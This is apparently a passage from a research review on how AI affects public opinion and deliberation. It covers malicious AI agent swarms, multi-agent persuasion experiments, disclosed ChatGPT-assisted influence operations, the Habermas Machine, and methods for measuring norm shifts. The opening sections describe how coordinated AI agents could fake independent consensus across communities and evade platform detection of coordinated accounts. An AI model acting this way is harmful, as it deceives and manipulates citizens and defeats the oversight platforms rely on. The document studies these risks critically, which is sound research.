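Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe how an operator might do this across many communities at once in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Platforms usually detect networks of fake accounts by their similar behavior, which a swarm could avoid.

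The agents would join separate communities, perhaps a veterans' forum and a parenting group, and make the same political point in each group's language. They could also like posts that agreed with them. Someone who saw the point in both places would think people with little in common had reached the same view independently. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus", and they expect people to respond to it more than to evidence and then repeat the message.

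Comments make an opinion seem much more widely accepted when they appear to come from independent people. Suppose a reader thinks a stranger is 1.5 times as likely to voice an opinion if it is widely accepted as if it isn't. Hearing it from ten independent strangers should multiply the reader's odds that it is widely accepted by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If one operator wrote all ten comments, they provide no more evidence than a single comment, so the odds should rise by a factor of 1.5 at most.

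Schroeder and colleagues support part of this argument with research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, and with laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. But they present the harms as "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms reward attention. It is still conjecture that a swarm could operate unnoticed for months, or that its apparent agreement would change what a population considers acceptable.

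Schroeder and colleagues cite the fake Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive, and that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. AI does make writing cheaper, but that doesn't guarantee a bigger audience. The agency's posts failed to reach most people, so a swarm of AI agents would also have to be better at finding readers.

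A swarm of AI accounts could also narrow the range of opinions people express without persuading anyone. Thousands of accounts could abuse a journalist or politician in ways that looked spontaneous, and the target might withdraw from public life before anyone found out the accounts were fake. People who share the target's views might then keep quiet.

### Pressure from agents that people know are artificial

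Fake accounts may sway people without fooling them completely. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had participants discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, and told them that the agents were AI. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Participants heard the same arguments however many agents there were, so the main difference was how many agents delivered them. The analysis covered 93 people.

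People felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one. On a scale from 1 to 7, their sense that they had to agree averaged 3.1 on one topic and 2.9 on the other with a single agent, compared with 3.8 and 3.7 with five. Even the higher scores are below the midpoint, so the pressure was mild. One participant compared five agents to a school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". People did not report that the larger group's opinions were more informative.

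More agents did not always change opinions more. When the agents disagreed with people, people moved 0.51 points towards the view of three agents on a six-point scale, but 0.16 points away from the view of a single agent. Five agents were not clearly more persuasive than one. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted five agents because they felt pushed. When the agents agreed with people, people's opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three.

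These results are tentative because each group had only about 30 people, and those who met five agents were almost seven years younger on average than the other participants. Younger people in that group also tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference. Some participants said they felt left out because the host, another AI agent, pointed out that everyone else agreed.

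*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing users several AI personas at once to counter the narrowing effect of a single chatbot voice. If Song and colleagues are right, this would help only when the personas disagreed with one another. A single AI participant can also broaden a discussion by supplying arguments that a group has missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two studies, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which a bot increased the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI. The researchers excluded the bot's comments from the count, so the increase came from the human participants.

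### AI agents in groups of 24

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of AI agents in 24-member groups that had to develop a shared way of describing a single tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the members at random, and each partner wrote one English sentence describing the figure. They then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, and the humans earned more money when the sentences were more alike. The humans knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

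The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

| AI agents | Humans | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than the all-human group, and the agents seemed to adapt to the humans. With eight or 12, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement fell. With 18, agreement recovered, but mostly because the humans adopted the agents' way of describing the figure.

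The groups of 3 and 18 agents agreed to a similar degree, but on very different descriptions. Words such as "rabbit" and "sit" were common in the group of 3, while the group of 18 settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 on how far they compared the figure to something in the real world, and the average was 0.80 with 3 agents and 0.05 with 18.

The agents had an advantage because they all ran on the same model. They started with similar descriptions and changed them less than the humans did. When Chen and colleagues told eight agents to stick to their own wording, agreement in the group fell by a further 10%, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. With eight agents on a weaker model, which was less consistent from round to round, agreement was 0.725 instead of 0.534.

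Judging by the participant numbers, each condition had only one group, which is a serious weakness. People in a group copy one another, so 24 similar descriptions are closer to one observation than to 24. Another all-human group might have reached much higher or lower agreement, and another group with three agents might never have thought of a rabbit. The fall and recovery in agreement could therefore be partly due to chance. Participants were also paid to match a stranger's description of a shape, while people discussing immigration have reasons to keep their own views. The experiment tested how a group forms a convention and did not measure which opinions the group would tolerate.

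After the game, participants looked back at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was AI. This estimate controls for how close the description was to their own and to the group's. But participants may have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description, so the ratings are not evidence that the suspicion came first.

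This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents. The six humans in that group also agreed less with their group's final description than the people in the group with three agents did. They had gone along with wording they didn't much like, which resembles Kuran's preference falsification, although they also earned money by doing so.

### What disclosed campaigns have achieved

Real campaigns that use fake crowds of commenters have had little visible success. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments, mostly praising President Marcos or attacking his vice-president. On Facebook, the company aimed to flood the comment sections. None of the comments OpenAI found received more than single-digit likes, shares or replies, and most received none.

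In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two campaigns that probably came from China. According to OpenAI, one campaign blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and its operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors. Invented identities like these could make a view seem common among ordinary people. But OpenAI reported that most posts in the other campaign, which dealt with technology and tariffs, attracted little or no visible engagement.

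The operations OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 had more success, mainly by other means. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

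NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI considers the furthest-reaching it has found. The Russians said they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist Stepan Bandera. A Polish news outlet reported on one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who support Bandera from entering. AI-made fakes were only a small part of the operation, and the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

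The Iranian operation used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. It also generated batches of social media comments, but these drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes another Russian operation, which used a supposed institute whose website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts. None of them had heard of the institute. Operators seem to have more success imitating a few trusted sources than inventing many ordinary people.

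Likes and shares, however, are an imperfect measure of whether fake comments create a false impression of consensus. A reader who scrolls past 40 comments praising a president may conclude that he is popular without liking any of them. High counts can also mislead. In another campaign, two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, but the operators had written many of the comments themselves, and OpenAI warned that the likes might also be fake. To measure an effect on perceived norms, researchers would need to know who saw the comments and what those people then thought others believed.

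These cases also come from one company, which can ban only accounts that use its own models and that it manages to detect. The best-hidden campaigns are the least likely to appear in its reports. The cases are therefore good evidence that many AI-written comments attract little interest, but weaker evidence about what a capable swarm could do.

### Suspicion of AI

If people suspect that many comments come from AI, they may stop treating them as evidence of public opinion, and false majorities would lose their influence. The reluctance that Chen and colleagues found supports this, but other experiments suggest that suspicion offers limited protection. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 51% of the people in networks that included an AI bot reported meeting one. They still tended to follow it and to seek out humans whose views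 were close to the bot's. The bot gave accurate information, so following it may have been sensible, and people might be warier of a bot that spread falsehoods.

Suspicion may also fail because norms depend on what other people believe. A woman who recognises the fake accounts in a thread may think they have fooled her colleagues. She would then expect her colleagues to find the accounts' view normal, and might keep her objections to herself. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes this plausible. It found that people think others are more easily influenced by bots than they are, and that exposure to bots strengthens this belief.

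Suspicion can also mislead people when the majority is real. Yan and colleagues found that people already overestimated how common bots were, and that exposure to them made this worse too. In the experiment with the accurate bot, 22% of the control group also reported meeting a bot. Suppose that 280 real people comment on a proposal and 168 of them, or 60%, support it. A reader who wrongly dismisses 80 of the supporters as AI will conclude that only 88 of 200 people, or 44%, are in favour.

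People who keep an opinion to themselves may stay silent if they dismiss those who voice it as bots, even when most of the silent people would rather speak. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may try to discredit real users by calling them bots, and that some bot operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated behaviour instead of judging the content of posts, and to offer users labels for posts that probably come from a swarm of AI agents. But real grassroots campaigns can also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a detector could mislabel them. Operators could also train their agents to imitate these campaigns. If readers can no longer tell whether a crowd is real, Schroeder and colleagues expect them to rely more on follower counts, verification badges and fame. Ordinary people would then have less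 influence over which opinions seem normal.

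## AI facilitators in organised deliberation

In an organised discussion, unlike a comment thread, people usually know who is taking part and what the AI is there to do. AI facilitators are attractive mainly because they could let many more people take part in careful discussion. An election gives millions of people an equal vote but doesn't require them to discuss anything, while a citizens' assembly gives a small group time to think but leaves everyone else out. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors, examines whether AI could ease this conflict between participation, equality and careful discussion.

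### The Habermas Machine

The essay builds on the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants never spoke to one another. Groups of about five spent 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and followed these steps:

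1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, each trying to express what the opinions have in common.
3. Another model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A program counts the predicted rankings as votes and selects the leading statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves and privately criticise the winner.
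6. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the participants vote again.

The way the program counts votes can change which statement wins. Suppose statement A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18. Of five people, two rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, C, A. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so a method that compares statements in pairs picks B, even though it is only one person's first choice. The Habermas Machine's rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

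To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference between the two sets in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat an experienced facilitator.

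The process also brought people's opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person changing sides can raise the figure by 40 points, so the average effect amounts to one such change in every five groups. Agreement didn't rise in a comparison experiment where people only read and rated one another's opinions. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the drafting and voting process matters more than having an AI run it.

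Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers tested whether groups moved towards the side that the AI's statements favoured. They found a positive but not statistically significant relationship (*p* = 0.15), which is weak reassurance because a modest influence could have produced the same result.

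These experiments used a language model that is now old, and later proposals are more ambitious. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves time for the organisers but not for the participants, who must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would remove the limit on how many people can be included. But citizens who never read their opponents' reasons would have no occasion to change their minds, so it is doubtful whether this would still count as deliberation.

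### Rephrasing messages between opponents

A facilitator can also help people who talk to each other directly. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, GPT-3 regularly offered one person three ways to rephrase a message before sending it. One restated the other person's point, another acknowledged their right to their view, and the third was simply more polite. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions.

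The assistant mainly benefited its users' partners, who didn't have it themselves. When it had offered at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to hear and respect political opponents, and the difference was about 6 points in conversations that ran to full length. The assistant didn't change people's positions on guns more than an ordinary conversation did.

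Democratic reciprocity is closer to acceptability than anything the persuasion experiments measured. Argyle and colleagues define it as granting opponents the same right to express their views that one wants for oneself, but they measured it with questions about respecting people who disagree on gun regulation and trying to see their perspective. Someone could do both and still think a particular demand, such as abolishing all background checks, is unacceptable. The improvement had also disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later.

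People in that experiment couldn't choose their partners, but online they can leave a conversation. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) let 711 Americans move between small chat rooms after each of four three-minute discussions. GPT-4o suggested messages to the participants. Some received suggestions that reinforced their own stance, while others received suggestions that also took account of the views of people in their room and were meant to find common ground.

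The researchers measured sorting as the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room. This correlation fell by 0.135 with the suggestions that considered other people and did not change significantly with the self-centred ones. But the self-centred suggestions made the average opinions of different rooms diverge faster than they did without AI. Only 6.4% of people changed their stance, so the suggestions mainly affected who talked to whom.

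This is direct evidence on whether people hear opposing views, and it shows that an assistant's instructions can make that more or less likely. The self-centred assistant had instructions to support the user's stance "even if it is divisive", which is blunter than most companies would allow. Huq and colleagues also found that people who relied more on AI sent more messages, so an assistant that only some participants like using could give those people a larger share of the discussion.

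### Talking to a chatbot before talking to people

A chatbot can influence a discussion before it begins if people use it to learn about the issue or rehearse their arguments. DeliberationBench, the test by Hewitt and colleagues that found no narrowing of the gap between Democrats and Republicans, is one way to judge that influence. It compares the chatbot's effect on opinion with that of a deliberative poll, in which citizens discuss an issue with the help of briefings and experts. If the chatbot moves people in the same direction as the poll did, the researchers count that in its favour, whichever direction it is.

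The researchers used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbots. For each, they compared the average change in opinion after a chatbot conversation with the average change in the poll. The two sets of changes were positively related, both for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and for those about AI (*p* = 0.01). People who had talked to a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the issue seems to have caused it. About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views.

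The test has an advantage over asking whether a chatbot is neutral, because people can accept a procedure as fair without agreeing in advance on what result it should produce. But the polls' organisers choose the experts and the briefing materials. A chatbot that learned from the same experts' writing could reproduce their blind spots and still score well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no poll is free of bias, that results go out of date, and that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They left out immigration partly because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

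More fundamentally, the benchmark compares results, while the case for deliberative polls depends on how people reach them. In a poll, participants who disagree have to answer each other. A chatbot can move average opinion in the same direction without anyone meeting an opponent. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this too, and advise developers against training models to score well on the benchmark.

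Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, studied what happens when people discuss an issue with a chatbot and then with an opponent. Eighty-three participants first discussed with a GPT-3.5 chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot either presented both sides, always disagreed or always agreed. Participants then discussed the question with a research assistant who followed a script and disagreed with them at first.

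| Chatbot | Changed their stance after the chatbot | Discussion turns in which they agreed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 31% | 39% |
| Opposing | 59% | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 33% | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed the stances of significantly more people than the balanced one did. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also changed significantly more than the reinforcing one. By the paper's counts, 16 of 27 people changed their stance with the opposing chatbot and 9 of 27 with the reinforcing one, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* is about 0.06). The paper counts people who became unsure as having changed their stance.

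People who had talked with the reinforcing chatbot later agreed more often with a human opponent. This is surprising, given the evidence that flattering chatbots make people more extreme. They may have picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner without becoming more open to persuasion. The opposing chatbot did more to make people reconsider, but they trusted it less, so they might not choose to use it. The study had fewer than 30 people in each group, covered one topic and used a partner whose script required the conversation to end in agreement. Its results are therefore only tentative evidence about how to prepare people for a discussion, and a larger study could easily overturn them.

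### Views that summaries leave out

When thousands of people answer a public consultation, officials may read only a summary, so they are unlikely to see an opinion it leaves out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise such answers. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had another 4,500 people rate AI summaries. They used the ratings to train a smaller model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

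For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers gathered 1,000 opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the rest, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions that really were unusual, and most models represented those less well too, by an average of 0.03 to 0.04. Random groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

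The people who felt they were in a minority overlapped by less than 10% with those who held unusual opinions. Someone who wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain, for example, might feel alone while sharing a common view. The summaries could reinforce this perceived norm. A person who already suspects that few others agree would find little trace of their opinion in an official summary and have more reason to keep quiet, as the spiral of silence predicts. This last step is conjecture, because the study didn't show these people the summaries and ask how they reacted.

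The audit measured these gaps, but imperfectly. The scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with people's ratings, and hesitant answers may be hard for anyone to summarise. The audit also compared models only with one another, not with human note-takers, who may leave out the same people. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) proposes a more direct check for parliamentary debates. The method extracts what a summary attributes to each speaker, which can reveal both omissions and misattributions.

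Minorities fared better with the Habermas Machine. They made up 29% of the participants in divided groups, and a text analysis estimated the weight of their opinions at 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the version revised after participants' criticisms. The groups were tiny, which made each person harder to overlook, but the increase suggests that minorities benefit when people can object to a draft, which most public consultations don't allow.

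Minorities may also be harder to protect in a large group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a system seeking approval from a thousand people might produce short, bland statements, and that it would be hard to check whether it had invented some of the opinions. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the results in stages. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. But if three people at every table hold the same minority view, and each table's statement mostly reflects the other seven, the next stage will start from 100 statements that appear to show agreement even though 300 residents hold a different view.

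### Agreement that hides a dispute

A common statement could also make the group seem more united than it is. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus. On this view, a machine that searches for the wording most people will approve may hinder the free exchange it is supposed to serve. People can approve a vague sentence for incompatible reasons, then discover their disagreement when someone has to write the law.

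Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair record without sharing every view in it. Their data are consistent with both interpretations. Participants said the final statement best expressed their current view in two-thirds of rounds, and still preferred their own original opinion in the other third. In 60% of rounds, they reported no change of view.

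If a published statement from a citizens' assembly omits a dispute, outsiders may conclude that the losing side's position has become eccentric. Such a statement could change perceived norms more easily than a private chatbot answer, because everyone can see it and it openly claims to reflect what other people think. The Habermas Machine experiments measured what participants thought of the statements, but did not test how divided outsiders would think the group had been after reading one. This harm is therefore still hypothetical, though researchers could test for it cheaply.

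The same is true of the worry that the sides will stop sharing basic facts. The Habermas Machine doesn't check claims, and its virtual assembly had no expert witnesses, so voting would not correct a false belief that all five members held. Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and recommend using the system only as part of a larger process.

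### Who stays away and who accepts the result

People who dislike AI may stay away from discussions that use it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a citizens' discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, and randomly varied whether an AI or a human performed each one. When AI performed the task, people were 0.15 standard deviations less interested in taking part and expected the quality of the discussion to be 0.22 standard deviations lower.

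These effects are small on average but uneven. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance, so most of the loss would come from sceptics. An AI-run assembly on facial recognition could then lack many of the people most likely to object to it, and its report would make their position look rarer than it is. Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise and organise arguments, which researchers tend to think it does best, but they didn't mind it checking facts.

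The survey is the clearest sign so far that AI facilitators could silence people, but it measured stated interest in a hypothetical event. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments mostly reported liking the process, but they had agreed to take part in a study, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about people who would refuse the invitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that the reluctance could fade as AI becomes ordinary, or grow if people start losing their jobs to AI.

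People who take part must also be willing to accept losing. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants' willingness to abide by a result depended more on whether it seemed justified and transparent than on whether they agreed with it. One participant admitted trusting the process when a proposal passed and questioning it when one failed, and another wanted to know "how the AI was programmed". These two comments don't show that AI makes people less willing to accept losing, because they come from individuals and some people would also question a vote run by humans. But they suggest that an organiser would have to explain how the AI was programmed and why the result was justified.

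An organiser who relies on a commercial model may be unable to explain it, because only the company knows how it trained the model. Switching to another company's model might also make the facilitator worse. Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they gave instructions but no special training. No study described here followed a public body through a change of supplier, so the danger of depending on one company remains hypothetical. A second supplier would partly protect against a sudden price rise or a withdrawn product, but it would not fix the neglect of people who feel outnumbered, because all 18 models in the audit had this fault.

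## How a shift could be detected

Most research on chatbots and politics measures private opinion, so researchers would need to ask different questions to detect a shift in the Overton window. They would also need far more participants and a way to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that changes public debate.

### What to ask

The simplest measure is to ask people every few months which positions are all right to voice in public. But respondents could take "all right" to mean legal, polite or sensible, and free speech has become a partisan subject. For example, pollsters have asked Americans since the 1950s whether they feel as free to speak their minds as they used to. Someone who says no today may be expressing a populist attitude rather than reporting that they hold back their opinions.

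Survey questions work better when they name a particular position and a concrete reaction, such as "Would you think less of a colleague who said this at work?" Researchers can also include positions that almost everyone accepts and others that almost nobody does. If the answers about those change too, people have probably started to interpret the question differently.

A second approach is to compare private and public answers. Researchers tell a random half of respondents that other people will see their choice, as in the Pittsburgh donation experiment. For views that people won't admit even to a pollster, researchers can use a list experiment. One group counts how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and another group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has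 revealed their own answer. These methods cover few positions at a time. The gap between private and public answers can close because people have changed their minds rather than become bolder, so researchers need to report both the private and the public figures.

A survey method from 2024, the "What Would You Say?" question, covers many more expressions at once. Respondents typically see 20 political phrases, such as "systemic racism" or "snowflake", and mark whether they would, might or wouldn't use each one. Researchers randomly vary the imagined listener, who may be a close friend or someone the respondent has just met. They then estimate two scores for each person from this model:

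probability of answering "might" or "would" = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−μ)), where μ = γ(α − *c*) + β

Here α is how far right the person's vocabulary is and β is their outspokenness. The phrase has a slant γ, which is positive for right-leaning phrases, and a position *c* on the same scale as α. Suppose a phrase has γ = 1 and *c* = 0, and a person has α = 1. If their β is 0 with a friend, μ is 1 and the probability is 73%. If their β falls to −1 with a stranger, the probability falls to 50%, even though their vocabulary is just as right-wing.

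In American experiments, people were much less outspoken with a new acquaintance than with a close friend, but their choice of phrases leaned no further left or right. If the gap between friends and acquaintances shrank over time for one phrase but not for others, that phrase would probably have become easier to say. However, participants only imagined their listeners, and in a small check, the vocabulary scores correlated at only 0.29 with the slant of people's tweets. The method measures willingness to speak, so it can't replace a question about acceptability.

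Newspaper archives go back further than any of these surveys. Kahmann and Heyer (2019), in *Measuring Context Change to Detect Statements Violating the Overton Window*, used articles from the German daily *taz* about refugees. They recorded which words appeared alongside "refugee" and its synonyms in 2013 and 2014, then scored sentences from 2015 by how unfamiliar their words were in that context. A score near 1 meant that almost none of a sentence's words had appeared in that context in the earlier articles.

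A headline about "warning shots" against refugees scored 0.9909, but a remark that educational success among migrants was no longer exotic scored 0.9904, and hardly anyone would call that taboo. As Kahmann and Heyer acknowledge, a new combination of words isn't necessarily unacceptable, and there is no agreed set of correctly labelled statements to test the method against. The method also can't distinguish a newspaper that adopts a phrase from one that quotes it to condemn it. Text analysis is therefore better for finding positions to ask about than for measuring their acceptability.

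### How many people a study needs

Eight weeks of covert arguments for or against a basic income moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that equals about 1.7 percentage points. If chatbots change acceptability by a similar amount, most existing studies are far too small to detect it.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and they count a result as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from studying a sample. For the estimate to pass 1.96 in 80% of studies, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) SD. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives

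*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people per group

Researchers can reduce this number by asking everyone the same questions before the study starts, because most of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences they already had. If the earlier answers explain 75% of that variation, only a quarter remains as noise, and *n* falls proportionally, from 13,600 to 3,400.

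Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measures of each person's opinion, which helped reduce their standard error to 0.018. Even so, if the true effect is 0.034, a repeat of their experiment would produce a significant result in a standard two-sided test only about half the time.

Recruitment is a serious obstacle. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and had 2,566 people in their main analysis. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 3,400 would take about 13 million invitations, roughly the number of voters with an email address on file in the three states they recruited from combined.

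Larger effects can be detected with far fewer people. An effect of 0.12 SD would need only about 1,100 people per group, even without participants' earlier answers. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month experiment, suggests a total of 600 to 900 people split into three groups. With 300 people per group and good baseline measures, the experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.11 SD, so a null result would not rule out smaller ones.

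### When norms spread to the comparison group

An experiment can underestimate a chatbot's effect if the comparison group is affected too, and a larger sample won't fix this. Suppose a chatbot makes its users more willing to say that their town should take fewer refugees. Their colleagues hear them and conclude that the view is acceptable. If acceptability rises by 6 points among users and 4 points among colleagues in the comparison group, the experiment will show an effect of only 2 points. This problem, called interference, is worst when norms spread from person to person.

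Velez and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their participants lived all over three states and few can have known each other. But for the same reason, their experiment couldn't have changed any community's norms.

Researchers can assign whole communities, such as union branches or student residences, to get a chatbot or go without, and compare the two groups. They can also give access to a quarter of the members in some communities and three-quarters in others. If people without access change more in communities where most members have it, the effect has spread to them.

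Assigning communities requires more people, because members of a community tend to resemble one another and each one adds less new information. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this as the share of variation that lies between communities. With *m* people from each community, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For 200 people and a ρ of 0.01, this is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99, so the required sample size roughly triples. The table assumes that ρ describes the variation left after the researchers adjust for earlier answers.

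| Design | People per group | Communities per group |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no earlier answers | 13,600 | – |
| Individuals, with earlier answers | 3,400 | – |
| Communities of 200, ρ = 0.01 | 10,200 | 51 |
| Communities of 200, ρ = 0.05 | 37,200 | 186 |

A ρ of 0.05 is plausible for norms, which are shared by definition. Surveying more people in each community doesn't solve the problem, because even with a ρ of 0.01, researchers would still need at least 34 communities per group, however many members answered.

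### Chatbots that change during a study

A chatbot can change several times in a few months, whereas the drug in a drug trial normally stays the same throughout. The company may replace the model, rewrite the system prompt or start to personalise answers without announcing it.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tracked such changes in 12 models. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, the researchers asked the models 573 questions in 22 versions each, most of them every day, and collected more than 16 million responses, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025).

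To compare so much text, they used a program that turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated how far each day's list **u** was from the model's average list **v** for the same question:

distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) ÷ (|**u**| |**v**|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. A lasting jump in the distance suggests that something in the system has changed, while a brief fluctuation is more likely to be noise.

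They also chose questions that would help identify the cause of any change in the answers. Some, such as those about a candidate's voting record before 2024, had answers that should not change with the news. Others were about the campaign, and 32, including school mathematics problems, had nothing to do with elections. An update to the whole model could affect the answers to all three kinds, while a new safeguard for political topics should not affect the answers to the mathematics problems.

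Lasting jumps appeared on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October jump in GPT-4o coincided with a version change, but Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two. The changes in wording were small. For instance, when asked to predict the vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more likely to begin its refusal with an apology.

The September 3 jump appeared in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Rival companies rarely update on the same day, so the cause may have been in the researchers' own software. The Perplexity model in the study also changed version that day. Cen and colleagues don't suggest this explanation, but the possibility is a good reason for auditors to log changes to their own tools.

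Their study also didn't test the chatbots most people use. They reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces, because the apps limited the number of questions and could tailor answers to earlier chats. Avoiding that would have meant creating new accounts every day. The models' answers also changed when a question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat", so auditors who never mention the user's politics will miss part of what real users see.

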